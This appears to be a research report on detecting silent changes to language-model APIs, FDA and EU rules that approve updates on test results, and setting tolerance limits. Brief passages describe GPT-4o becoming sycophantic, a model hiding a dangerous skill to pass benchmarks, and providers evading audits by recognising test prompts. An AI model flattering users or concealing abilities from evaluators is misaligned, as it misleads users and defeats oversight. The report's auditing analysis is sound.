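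The test on the algebra questions measured the change in accuracy on each question and then averaged the absolute changes, so gains could not cancel losses. A customer who compared only the two total scores would have detected less, so the result does not show that average accuracy is a good detector.

Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of one parameter in 1,024. The algebra questions reliably detected removal only when it reached one parameter in 16, and model equality testing only when it reached half. All three methods had difficulty detecting small amounts of LoRA fine-tuning, which changed the model much less than ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps.

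Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They looked for abrupt shifts that were large both in absolute terms and compared with the endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on the 19 run by OpenAI. Thirty-four of the changes were in open models, though these also made up most of the sample.

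The providers did not confirm any of these changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier cases, two companies did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of the latter, Nebius, added that it changes its services regularly. Outsiders can use statistical tests to detect a change, but they need the provider's help to learn what changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether providers' public documents give them that information, and warns that customers may no longer be receiving the model described in compliance documents.

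The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, returned log-probabilities. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and answer it with the old model. Because the test uses only the first token, it could miss a change that affects only answer length.

### Detecting changes from text alone

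*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced B3IT, a method that uses few tokens and needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. These answers are the easiest to change because a small shift in probabilities can reverse the top two options, which is also why compression mostly changes answers where the gap between those options is narrow.

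The effect is strongest when the temperature is close to zero. A model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the first leads by d points, its probability at temperature T is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose the temperature T is 0.001. If the two tokens are tied, each has a probability of 50 per cent. A tiny update that puts the first token ahead by 0.01 raises its probability to 99.995 per cent. If the first token had already led by 1, its probability would have been practically 100 per cent both before and after the update. The paper proves that, in general, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become ever easier to detect on tied prompts and ever harder to detect on the rest.

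To find such prompts, the auditor sends many very short candidates three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Limited numerical precision and varying rounding make exact ties common enough to find, though in theory they should be extremely rare. The search found at least one suitable prompt for 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. The auditor then records 50 answers to each chosen prompt and later compares them with a few new answers.

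In tests on altered open models, B3IT reached an area under the curve of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached only 0.61 at that price and needed $67 to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public records confirmed one of these changes, showing that it had started redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

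The chosen prompts may stop working after an update, because the ties move. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for every model, so no new search is needed. It adds up evidence continuously, and the auditor can stop at any time without invalidating the result. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) uses the fact that models differ in which answers they give most often when asked for something random, such as a number. The distribution of these one-token answers can help identify a model.

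Some providers might recognise unusual prompts like these and treat them differently. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore designed a test whose queries have no detectable pattern. The auditor runs an authentic copy of the model and has it answer each prompt many times. As *AgentProv* (2026) explains, the test scores every answer by how highly the model ranks its tokens. If the service runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the scores of the local answers. Too many scores near the top or bottom suggest a different model. Customers can use this test only for models they can run themselves.

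### Close substitutes and honest differences

The accuracy of these tests depends heavily on which models they compare. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried model equality testing on cases where they knew whether the model was genuine. The test wrongly flagged 4.67 per cent of the genuine services and missed 18.67 per cent of the substitutes. Misses are most likely when the substitute's output is much like the original's, which may happen when the two are slightly different versions from the same family, as they often are after an update.

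Model equality testing did worse in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). It detected the quantization of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, often little more than the 5 per cent expected from false alarms. Benchmarks did not solve the problem, as the average MMLU scores of five models and their 8-bit versions differed by less than half a point.

Cai and colleagues also found that differences in serving software can cause false alarms. They compared commercial services with their own copies of two open models, setting both to choose the most probable token every time. The full answers to 100 prompts never matched exactly. An auditor who uses a local copy as the reference may therefore detect a difference in serving software rather than in the model. Comparing a service's answers with its own earlier ones avoids this problem.

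Honest providers also choose different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit for substituted models should accept all these legitimate settings. They set the alarm thresholds high enough to do so, then simulated a provider that secretly sent 10 per cent of requests to a cheaper model. With 200 short answers, neither model equality testing nor the rank-based test detected the substitution at all. Mei and colleagues had to adapt both methods to their experiment, so the originals might do better under other conditions.

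Their own method calculates how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

sₜ is the surprise at token t, or −ln of its probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise at that point under the model's probabilities, and the sums run over the tokens in the answer. The auditor first adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the z scores across all answers are centred on zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. The auditor then counts the answers with a z above 3. A few are normal, but a large number suggests that another model wrote them.

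The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 genuine endpoints. When a substitute model answered 10 per cent of the requests, the method detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But when the substitute was the model's immediate predecessor, running on its developer's own platform and writing long answers, the method detected it at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests.

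This approach suits a customer who wants to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. It is less suitable for detecting changes in behaviour, because it is designed to ignore many changes to temperature and penalties. A customer whose software depends on those settings would want to know about such changes.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also cause a false alarm. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that audits could flag honest models partway through a long conversation if the reference answers came from new conversations. It addresses this by giving the reference model the same conversation history before comparing the answers.

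### When a difference matters

The most sensitive tests can detect changes that no customer would notice. Log-probability tracking, for example, can detect a single step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation. With enough samples, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so a low p-value shows that the distributions differ but not that the difference matters. The distance between the distributions is more informative, but the programming results of Gao and colleagues show that it does not reliably predict accuracy. To decide whether to accept a change, customers have to test the model on the tasks they use it for.

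A test can also find no difference because its prompts miss the change. If an update affects only 1 per cent of possible prompts, a random set of 25 has a 78 per cent chance of including none of them (0.99²⁵ = 0.78). Collecting more answers to the same 25 prompts would not help. Random prompts are even less likely to reveal a change that appears only in special circumstances, such as a hidden instruction triggered by a particular phrase.

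Faults that affect only some servers are also hard to detect. Anthropic's misrouting at first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests. A B3IT check sends 15 requests, three for each of five prompts. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, there would be an 11 per cent chance that at least one of the 15 was. One odd answer out of 15 would probably not have raised an alarm. At the peak of 16 per cent, the chance of at least one misrouted request would have been 93 per cent, but most of the 15 answers would still have come from the right servers.

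Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as an inexpensive first check that can prompt a fuller investigation. This is a better use of such tests than treating an alarm as proof of harm or its absence as proof that nothing has changed.

### Moonshot's acceptance threshold for Kimi models

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the open Kimi models, has published a test that focuses on tool calls, which customers depend on directly. In a tool call, a model sends a request to another program, for example to search a database. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across the companies that host it.

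The verifier sends the same requests to a vendor and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls that have the required format. The other, trigger similarity, shows how far the two services agree about when to call a tool. It is an F1 score:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of requests on which both services call a tool, b the number on which only the vendor does, and c the number on which only Moonshot does. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, the documentation for a testing program that includes the verifier, gives a rough acceptance threshold of 0.73.

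That threshold allows considerable differences. In the November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the official service finished 1,958 requests with a tool call. A vendor could also make 1,958 calls, all in the correct format, and pass with only 1,430 of them on the same requests. The totals would match even though each service made 528 calls on requests where the other made none. A vendor that made calls only on requests where Moonshot's service also did could pass with 42 per cent fewer calls.

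The test uses a temperature of 1, so even two runs of the official service would sometimes disagree. The right threshold depends on how much of the disagreement comes from this randomness. A limit of 0.73 would be strict if two official runs typically scored 0.75, but lenient if they typically scored 0.95. Even so, a published threshold lets customers see how much difference Moonshot accepts and choose a stricter limit if they need one.

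The verifier has already exposed faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used it to check Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Moonshot's own service had made thousands of tool calls with no formatting errors, but the results on vLLM were very different.

Moonshot later expanded the project with a new verifier that checks sampling settings before it runs any benchmark, because incorrect settings had caused many of the strange scores users reported, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The verifier then tests image reading, tool calls, programming and mathematics. The mathematics problems require long answers, which can reveal compression damage that short tests miss. The baseline is the official service's scores, including an average of 98.4 per cent over 32 attempts on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. Customers still need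 to set a margin for how far below the baseline a vendor may fall.

The full set of tests took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, so customers could not repeat it every hour. They could run it once when choosing a vendor, then use a one-token test to decide when to run the full set again.

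## Rules that approve updates on test results: medical devices and general-purpose AI

Moonshot AI's threshold only helps customers choose a host, but regulators can decide which updates a developer may release. Some of their rules base that decision on tests that compare the new version with an old one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies such rules to medical devices that contain AI. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models exempts a new model from some safety checks if it appears no more dangerous than an earlier one.

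### Predetermined change control plans

A device maker generally needs new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that affects what the device is for or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can be such a change, so a company that retrains every few months might have to apply each time. To avoid this, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application for the device. The plan describes future changes, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The maker can then release those changes without applying again.

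The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The FDA's December 2024 version has the same three parts and explains what each should contain:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and its expected effect on performance. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update.
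- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the study design, the performance measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will reduce the risks.

The maker should test the feature it meant to improve and any other specifications that the change might affect, and compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If the new version fails the criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record it and not release the change. The maker may test again if the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Without that limit, a maker could repeat a test until the new version passed. A bad version with a 5 per cent chance of passing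 any single attempt has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

The FDA addresses subgroups mainly through the test data. It wants these data to represent the device's intended patients by race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, and generally to come from different hospitals or other sites than the training data. It also wants to know whether the data adequately represent identifiable subgroups, including combinations of these traits. But if the acceptance criteria apply only to the total, an update can pass a representative test even though it performs worse in a small group. Setting a criterion for each group would prevent this, but would require much more data. If a model detects 87 per cent of cases in a group, and the test includes 100 of those cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends more than six points either side, which is too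 wide to confirm that a new version is within two points of the old one.

A plan can cover retraining on new data, support for a new brand of scanner, or use in a particular subgroup once the maker has enough data on that subgroup. It cannot change the device's intended use. The maker will probably need a new submission for a significant change that is not in the plan, or for a planned change that did not follow the protocol. The maker generally needs one to change the plan too. The guidance is not binding, but makers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. If they do not, the agency can seize devices or seek an injunction.

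Users may find it hard to learn what a plan allows. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but makers can leave out trade secrets. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes the plan for an Apple Watch feature that checks pulse data for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The plan listed software changes that defined "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms, and included a protocol for checking them. A user could not tell from that outline how much accuracy an update might lose.

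These plans suit devices with a clear measure of accuracy, such as the share of strokes detected. It is less clear how to write acceptance criteria for a device that produces free text. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards.

### How small losses add up

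*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies what could happen if a manufacturer could release any update that passed a fixed set of tests. It draws on drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be non-inferior to an existing one, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. If each trial compares the new drug only with the most recently approved one, quality can decline a little each time, which statisticians call bio-creep.

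Suppose a model is 90 per cent accurate, the margin is two points, and the maker compares each version only with its predecessor. Successive versions could be 88, 86, 84, 82 and 80 per cent accurate. Each is within the margin of the one before, but accuracy has fallen by ten points after five updates.

Losing the full ten points is unlikely if the tests are sound, because a non-inferiority test usually rejects a version that is worse by the whole margin. Smaller losses are more likely to pass. If the measured difference has a standard error of half a point, a version that is actually two points worse has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but one that is one point worse has about a 64 per cent chance. If five updates that each lost one point were approved, the total loss would be five points.

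Feng and colleagues therefore considered a stricter rule, under which a new version must also be better in some way. Diagnostic software usually has at least two measures: sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. If mₖ is a version's result on measure k and εₖ is the margin for that measure, the new version is acceptable if:

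mₖ(new) ≥ mₖ(old) − εₖ for every measure k

mₖ(new) > mₖ(old) for at least one measure k

This still does not prevent decline. One of their examples is ContaCT, software that looks for blocked large arteries in brain scans, which had a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 89 per cent when the FDA authorised it. Suppose a maker started from those figures, with a margin of two points for each, and alternated between two kinds of update. The first lowers sensitivity by two points and raises specificity by one, giving 85 and 90. The second does the reverse, giving 86 and 88. Each update is within the margin when compared with the one before, but each pair lowers both measures by a point. After ten updates, sensitivity would be 82 per cent and specificity 84 per cent.

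A company might do this without meaning to, for example by making its model simpler or cheaper, or by repeatedly fitting it too closely to the training data. But Feng and colleagues also point out that drug companies have made changes of no benefit to patients for financial reasons. Competitors find it difficult to compare their own product with one that keeps changing, and the company can sell each version as an improvement.

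### Testing the approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies for approving updates, with a margin of five points for both sensitivity and specificity. They ran each simulation 50 times.

In the first simulation, the maker's proposals slowly got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity and specificity of the version in use at the end.

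| Policy | Steady decline: sensitivity / specificity (%) | Improvement, then ups and downs: sensitivity / specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 / 78.7 | 69.7 / 69.7 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1 / 71.2 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5 / 71.9 | 80.1 / 80.1 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9 / 77.8 | 74.9 / 74.9 |
| Compare with all approved versions, fixed error budget | 77.8 / 78.1 | 79.9 / 79.9 |
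| Compare with all approved versions, budget grows with improvement | 77.7 / 78.2 | 79.9 / 79.9 |

When the maker compared each proposal only with the last approved version, the device steadily lost about seven points on both measures over an average of nine updates. Comparing with the original limited this loss to about one point. But in the second simulation, the device improved by about ten points before it began to fluctuate, so a later version could lose much of that gain and still beat the original. Under the policy of comparing with the original, an average of 42 updates passed, and the device finished about five points lower than under the stricter policies.

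The last two policies require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and they limit the expected number of bad approvals. In the simulations, this limit was fixed at 0.2 in any period of 15 rounds. Each new proposal uses part of the allowance until it falls outside that period. If the maker submits one proposal per round and divides the allowance evenly, each has a little over a 1 per cent chance of a false approval, compared with 5 per cent under the simpler policies.

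The other policy increases a maker's budget each time a version of its device proves better than the current benchmark. That version then becomes the new benchmark. Two new benchmarks in a period would raise the budget from 0.2 to 0.6.

Strict policies delay good updates as well as bad ones. In a third simulation, the maker kept retraining the same model on a growing dataset. Under every policy that allowed updates, the final model had a sensitivity of about 95 or 96 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the original. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 92 per cent if the FDA approved everything, 84 per cent if it compared each version with the last, and 82.5 per cent under the two strict policies. Strict policies also did worse in a fourth simulation, where the improvements were large, but it is unclear by how much. Feng and colleagues write that the final models under one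 strict policy and the last-version policy differed by 4 per cent on average, but their table lists a final sensitivity and specificity of 80.2 per cent for both models.

The FDA advises comparing each new version with both the original and the last one, which combines two of these policies. Feng and colleagues did not simulate this combination. It should prevent a device from falling far below its original standard, but it can let the device gradually lose later improvements. For example, if accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent and then falls by two points in each of five updates, every version passes both comparisons with a two-point margin, although accuracy ends back at 80 per cent. A comparison with all approved versions would reject the second of those five updates, because its accuracy of 86 per cent is four points below the best version's.

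The FDA also guards against drift when it authorises new devices. Many makers get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before those changes. The changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

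All of these policies work with averages, so they would accept a new version that has the same sensitivity but misses different people. That may not matter much for a patient who has one scan, but a patient whose doctor compares results over several years could appear to have recovered or relapsed when only the software had changed.

The policies also assume that the patient population stays broadly the same. When Feng and colleagues let conditions change so that each version was sometimes better and sometimes worse than its predecessor, the fixed-budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 63 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the device that was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) examined how to control errors when the data shift over time.

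### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm. Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full risk assessment before a developer puts a model on the market. The developer must identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, reduce them and assess the model again. Every assessment must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer reports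 the results to the EU's AI Office.

An update requires a new assessment if the developer has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer have materially changed what the model can do or tends to do. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the update. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

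The developer can skip some of the work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It decides this separately for each risk, and three conditions must hold:

1. The developer has looked for risks and does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. On relevant "light-weight benchmarks", all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
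3. The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The developer must also allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If all the conditions hold for a risk, the developer does not have to get outside experts to evaluate the model for that risk before release, give independent researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If they hold for every risk, it can also skip the report's regular six-monthly update. It must still send the AI Office a report that justifies its use of the provision.

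The reference model must normally have passed a full assessment. This seems to rule out the chain of small steps that causes bio-creep, because a model that skipped parts of the assessment would not qualify as the next reference, but the Code does not state this outright. It also lets any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 serve as a reference without a full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exception probably matters less each year, as new models increasingly outscore those of mid-2025.

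If a reference model loses its status, for example because researchers find a serious danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. During that time, the new model can apparently stay on the market with less scrutiny than it would otherwise need.

Developers send their justification to the AI Office, and the public summary is optional for these models. Outsiders can therefore do little to check how often developers relied on the provision in 2026 or how they interpreted "negligible".

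### What equal benchmark scores show about danger

Most claims of equivalence are meant to show that a model is no worse, for example after compression. Under the benchmark condition, a developer wants to show that its model is no better at dangerous tasks, so a lower score counts in the model's favour. Requiring every benchmark to stay level is also stricter than looking at one average, in which a loss in chemistry could cancel out a gain in virology.

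Gains and losses can still cancel out within a benchmark score. This alone does not make the newer model more dangerous, but the model could be more dangerous if the virology questions it newly answers correctly cover a step that had stopped people from making a weapon.

A low score can also reflect how a model answers rather than what it can do. GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell in 2023 when the model stopped showing its working, and a different prompt might have restored it. A model with a dangerous skill hidden in the same way would meet the benchmark condition. For a full assessment, the Code requires developers to make a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities, including by fine-tuning it. Developers should do the same for the light-weight benchmarks, because a poor effort makes the exemption easier to get.

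Ability benchmarks are even weaker evidence about safeguards. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals while its knowledge stays the same, so an update could meet the second condition and still make the model easier to misuse. The third condition covers safeguards, but only differences that the developer knows about or could foresee. A developer that has not tested refusals may not know that they have changed. However, several studies have found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless, so a developer could hardly call the change unforeseeable and should test refusals before relying on the exemption.

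### Developers' own rules

Many developers also have their own safety policies, which set out when a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for further precautions. Unlike most of the other companies, xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmark scores to judge whether a model had reached a threshold.

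A numerical rule is easy to check and hard to reinterpret after the results are in, but it is only as good as the benchmark. If a policy also relies on expert judgement, the company can consider impressions such as the GPT-4o testers' feeling that the model was slightly off. However, a company under pressure to release can also explain away a bad result more easily.

METR has also written a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. It allows them to use low-cost tests as long as their models meet certain conditions. One condition is that a model's general ability stays below a set level, for example that of the leading models of early 2024. Another is that the model scores substantially lower than those models, and than human experts, on inexpensive benchmarks. Developers whose models no longer meet the conditions must do more thorough evaluations.

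This rule differs from the EU provision in how much room it leaves for error. A model that scores 30 per cent where the reference scored 60 is probably less capable, even if the test is noisy or the prompts were poor. If both score 60, a small error could hide a real increase. Both rules avoid drift if the reference stays fixed. A developer that kept moving the date in METR's template forward would lose that protection, because the leading models' level of ability may be harmless in one year but not in a later one.

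### The cost of testing and the cost of skipping it

The main argument for these shortcuts is that full testing takes time that developers could spend on models more likely to be dangerous. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. If every update needed that long, a developer would have to wait a month to release a harmless correction. Developers might then release small changes in batches, which would make any fault harder to trace.

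Delay can also prolong harm. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI changed the system prompt within days and then restored the old version. A rule requiring weeks of tests before any change would have left the faulty model in use. Restoring an old version is also the safest use of a shortcut, since the developer has already assessed the same parameters. In medicine, the third simulation by Feng and colleagues shows how much patients could lose if regulators blocked every update.

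The case against these rules is strongest for the EU provision, because the developer decides whether its own model qualifies. The provision does not specify how large a negligible margin can be, or require developers to choose the benchmarks before seeing the scores. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a maker's criteria before the maker trains the new version. The EU exemption also removes the outside evaluators, who would be most likely to notice a difference the developer missed. It would be safer to exempt developers from repeating their own tests but still require a short outside check of the new model.

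Feng and colleagues doubt that any fully automatic policy can both approve good updates quickly and limit errors indefinitely. They suggest a comprehensive expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. The EU's six-monthly report could serve as that review for general-purpose models, but developers need not update it that often for a model they have judged similarly safe for every risk.

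## What the cases share and how to test for preserved behaviour

The table compares eleven updates. "Moved" marks those in which the headline metric itself changed.

| Update | Headline metric | What changed | Why the metric missed it | Test that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Llama 2 model, compressed to 4 bits | PIQA accuracy identical | 6.1 per cent of results flipped | Gains and losses cancelled | Comparing grades question by question |
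| Llama 3.1 8B, compressed with 4-bit GPTQ | MMLU accuracy level | A third of the MATH-500 score lost | MMLU needs no long reasoning | A separate limit for mathematics |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Moved: SuperGPQA up 1.4 points | 4.4 per cent of questions reliably worse | Gains outnumbered losses | Many answers to each question |
| BERT, fine-tuned again with a new seed | MNLI accuracy within 1.2 points | Accuracy on swapped sentences anywhere from 0 to 66 per cent | The shortcut seldom fails on MNLI | Sentences that defeat the shortcut |
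| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Offline evaluations and A/B test good | More flattery and agreement | No launch test covered sycophancy, and users liked the answers | A sycophancy test |
| Models fine-tuned to sound warm | MMLU and GSM8K about level in four of five | 7.4 points more errors on factual questions | Standard tests contain no upset or mistaken users | Open questions that include false beliefs |
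| Claude's serving code, August 2025 | Benchmarks showed no clear fault | Wrong tokens and misrouted requests | Claude often recovered, and few requests were affected at first | Exact checks of token selection, and tests on live servers |
| Claude Code's system prompt, April 2026 | Level for weeks, then moved: down 3 per cent on a broader set | Worse programming answers | The first set of tests was too narrow | The broader set, before release |
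| BLOOM-176B's training code | Training loss fell normally | Copies of the same layer drifted apart | The loss did not depend on merging the copies | Checking that the copies stay identical |
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Moved: prime-number accuracy down 33 points | The usual answer, and whether the model showed its working | The score depended on the mix of numbers | Separate scores for primes and composites |
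| Simulated medical device, updated repeatedly | Each new version passed against the last | About seven points lost on both measures | The standard fell with each update | Comparison with every approved version |

OpenAI described GPT-4o's offline results only as generally good, so they may have moved too.

For the compressed Llama 2 model, comparing the grades in the existing test results was enough to find evidence of the change. No new analysis of the same scores would have helped for BERT, GPT-4o and BLOOM, because those scores barely depended on what had changed.

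A rising score does not show that behaviour is preserved either. In all six of Xu and Wu's comparisons in which the average rose, results on some items became reliably worse. *M³-Test* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures and found that a newer, more accurate model failed one in five of the requests that its predecessor had handled under every condition.

### When the headline metric is enough

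Suppose a company uses a model to label millions of photographs for a search engine. It tests each version on a random sample of those photographs, every wrong label costs the same, and nobody relies on any particular label. If an update spoils 60 labels and corrects 60 others, nobody is worse off on balance. With G regressions and R recoveries, the update changes the company's costs by:

c × (G − R) + s × (G + R)

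Here c is the harm from a wrong answer and s is the harm from a changed answer, such as the time spent rechecking it. If s is zero and c is the same for every item, the company only needs to know the change in accuracy. If s is a tenth of c, the 120 changes do as much harm as 12 extra errors.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* argues for relying on accuracy, based on tests with more than 20,000 questions. One 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 8.7 per cent of results, but its accuracy was 0.04 points higher than the original's. A rule against more than 5 per cent flips would have rejected it, although nothing in the results suggests that it was worse. The same rule would have accepted a version of Llama 3.3 70B that flipped only 4.2 per cent of results but lost 0.3 points of accuracy, a drop that two of the paper's three significance tests detected. Accuracy also revealed what was probably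 a bug in the serving software, when a 4-bit version of the 70B model scored 17.7 per cent instead of 57.2. But the significance tests use the grades on individual questions, so the paper's method still requires more data than the two models' average accuracies.

Fuller tests also take time and money, especially tests of subgroups, conduct and rare failures, but some can be shortened. *When LLMs get significantly worse* ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which the result never changed. Leaving these out almost halved the test, which still picked up 86 per cent of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 89 per cent of those caused by another. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) checked whether one model was at least two points better than another, and stopped as soon as the answer was clear. On average, this took 63 per cent of the examples needed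 for a fixed-size test.

Few of the cases meet all the conditions. Jordan's retrained image classifiers come close when they sort photographs like those in the test, because the differences in accuracy between runs were mostly due to chance. The 8-bit Llama model also comes close for bulk work that resembles the benchmarks.

In the other cases, the metrics fail for different reasons. MMLU does not represent the work of a customer who uses a compressed model for mathematics, and GPT-4o's evaluations did not represent conversations in which users wanted reassurance. In medicine, a missed stroke does far more harm than a false alarm. Changes that cancel out in a metric also harm people when a retrained loan model refuses an applicant whom the old one would have accepted, or when Sol's extra opening line breaks a customer's program.

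### Setting the tolerance bands

Where the conditions fail, the developer needs a separate limit for each property that matters. Suppose a company wants to replace the model behind its customer-service chatbot with a cheaper version. It might choose these limits:

| Property | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | Difference in accuracy | Within 2 points |
| Correct answers in Welsh | Difference in accuracy on Welsh questions | Within 2 points |
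| Answers that staff have already approved | Negative flips | At most 3 per cent |
| Resistance to customers' mistaken beliefs | Rise in errors when the customer states a false belief | At most 1 point |
| Privacy | Share of conversations that reveal another customer's data | Below 1 in 10,000 |

The more harm a change could do, the stricter its limit should be. If the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month and a wrong answer costs £5 to put right, each percentage point of accuracy lost costs £5,000 a month. If the cheaper version saves £15,000 a month, a fall of three points would cancel the saving, while a limit of two points would preserve at least £5,000 of it. A leak of personal data does much more damage than a wrong answer, so its limit is far stricter.

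Variation between runs of the old model also matters. Two runs of the same model differ in accuracy only by chance, and that difference shrinks as the test grows, but the share of results that flip does not. *When LLMs get significantly worse* reran Llama 3.1 8B and found that 1.3 per cent of results flipped, rising to 2.7 per cent on different hardware. About half of these flips were negative, so a limit of 0.5 per cent on negative flips would have rejected the original model. The company should therefore run the old version twice before it sets a limit on flips.

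Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, based a tolerance on such variation. They changed only Llama 3's sampling settings, measured how far the distribution of toxicity scores moved, and accepted any new version whose scores moved no further. Their test detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on other tasks, but fewer when they used looser tolerances. As with the variation between seeds, a tolerance set this way cannot replace a judgement about harm.

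Stricter limits have a price. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* measures how much the next-token distributions of the original and compressed models overlap:

overlap = Σ min[P(v), Q(v)]

This equals one minus the total variation, and it is the chance that the two models choose the same token when their random draws are matched as well as possible. An average overlap of 99 per cent required five to six bits per parameter. Keeping benchmark scores within the original model's run-to-run range took as few as 3.3 bits, depending on the model. A developer who needs to preserve only benchmark scores can therefore save a good deal of memory.

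For free text, the measure should usually ignore harmless rewording. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect several answers from each version and convert them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then use a shuffling test to check whether answers resemble each other less across versions than within the same version. They point out that finding no shift in meaning does not show that the two output distributions are identical.

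The developer must choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs by their loss. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods that remain valid when the margin depends on the data. A simpler option is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, and let readers compare it with their own tolerance.

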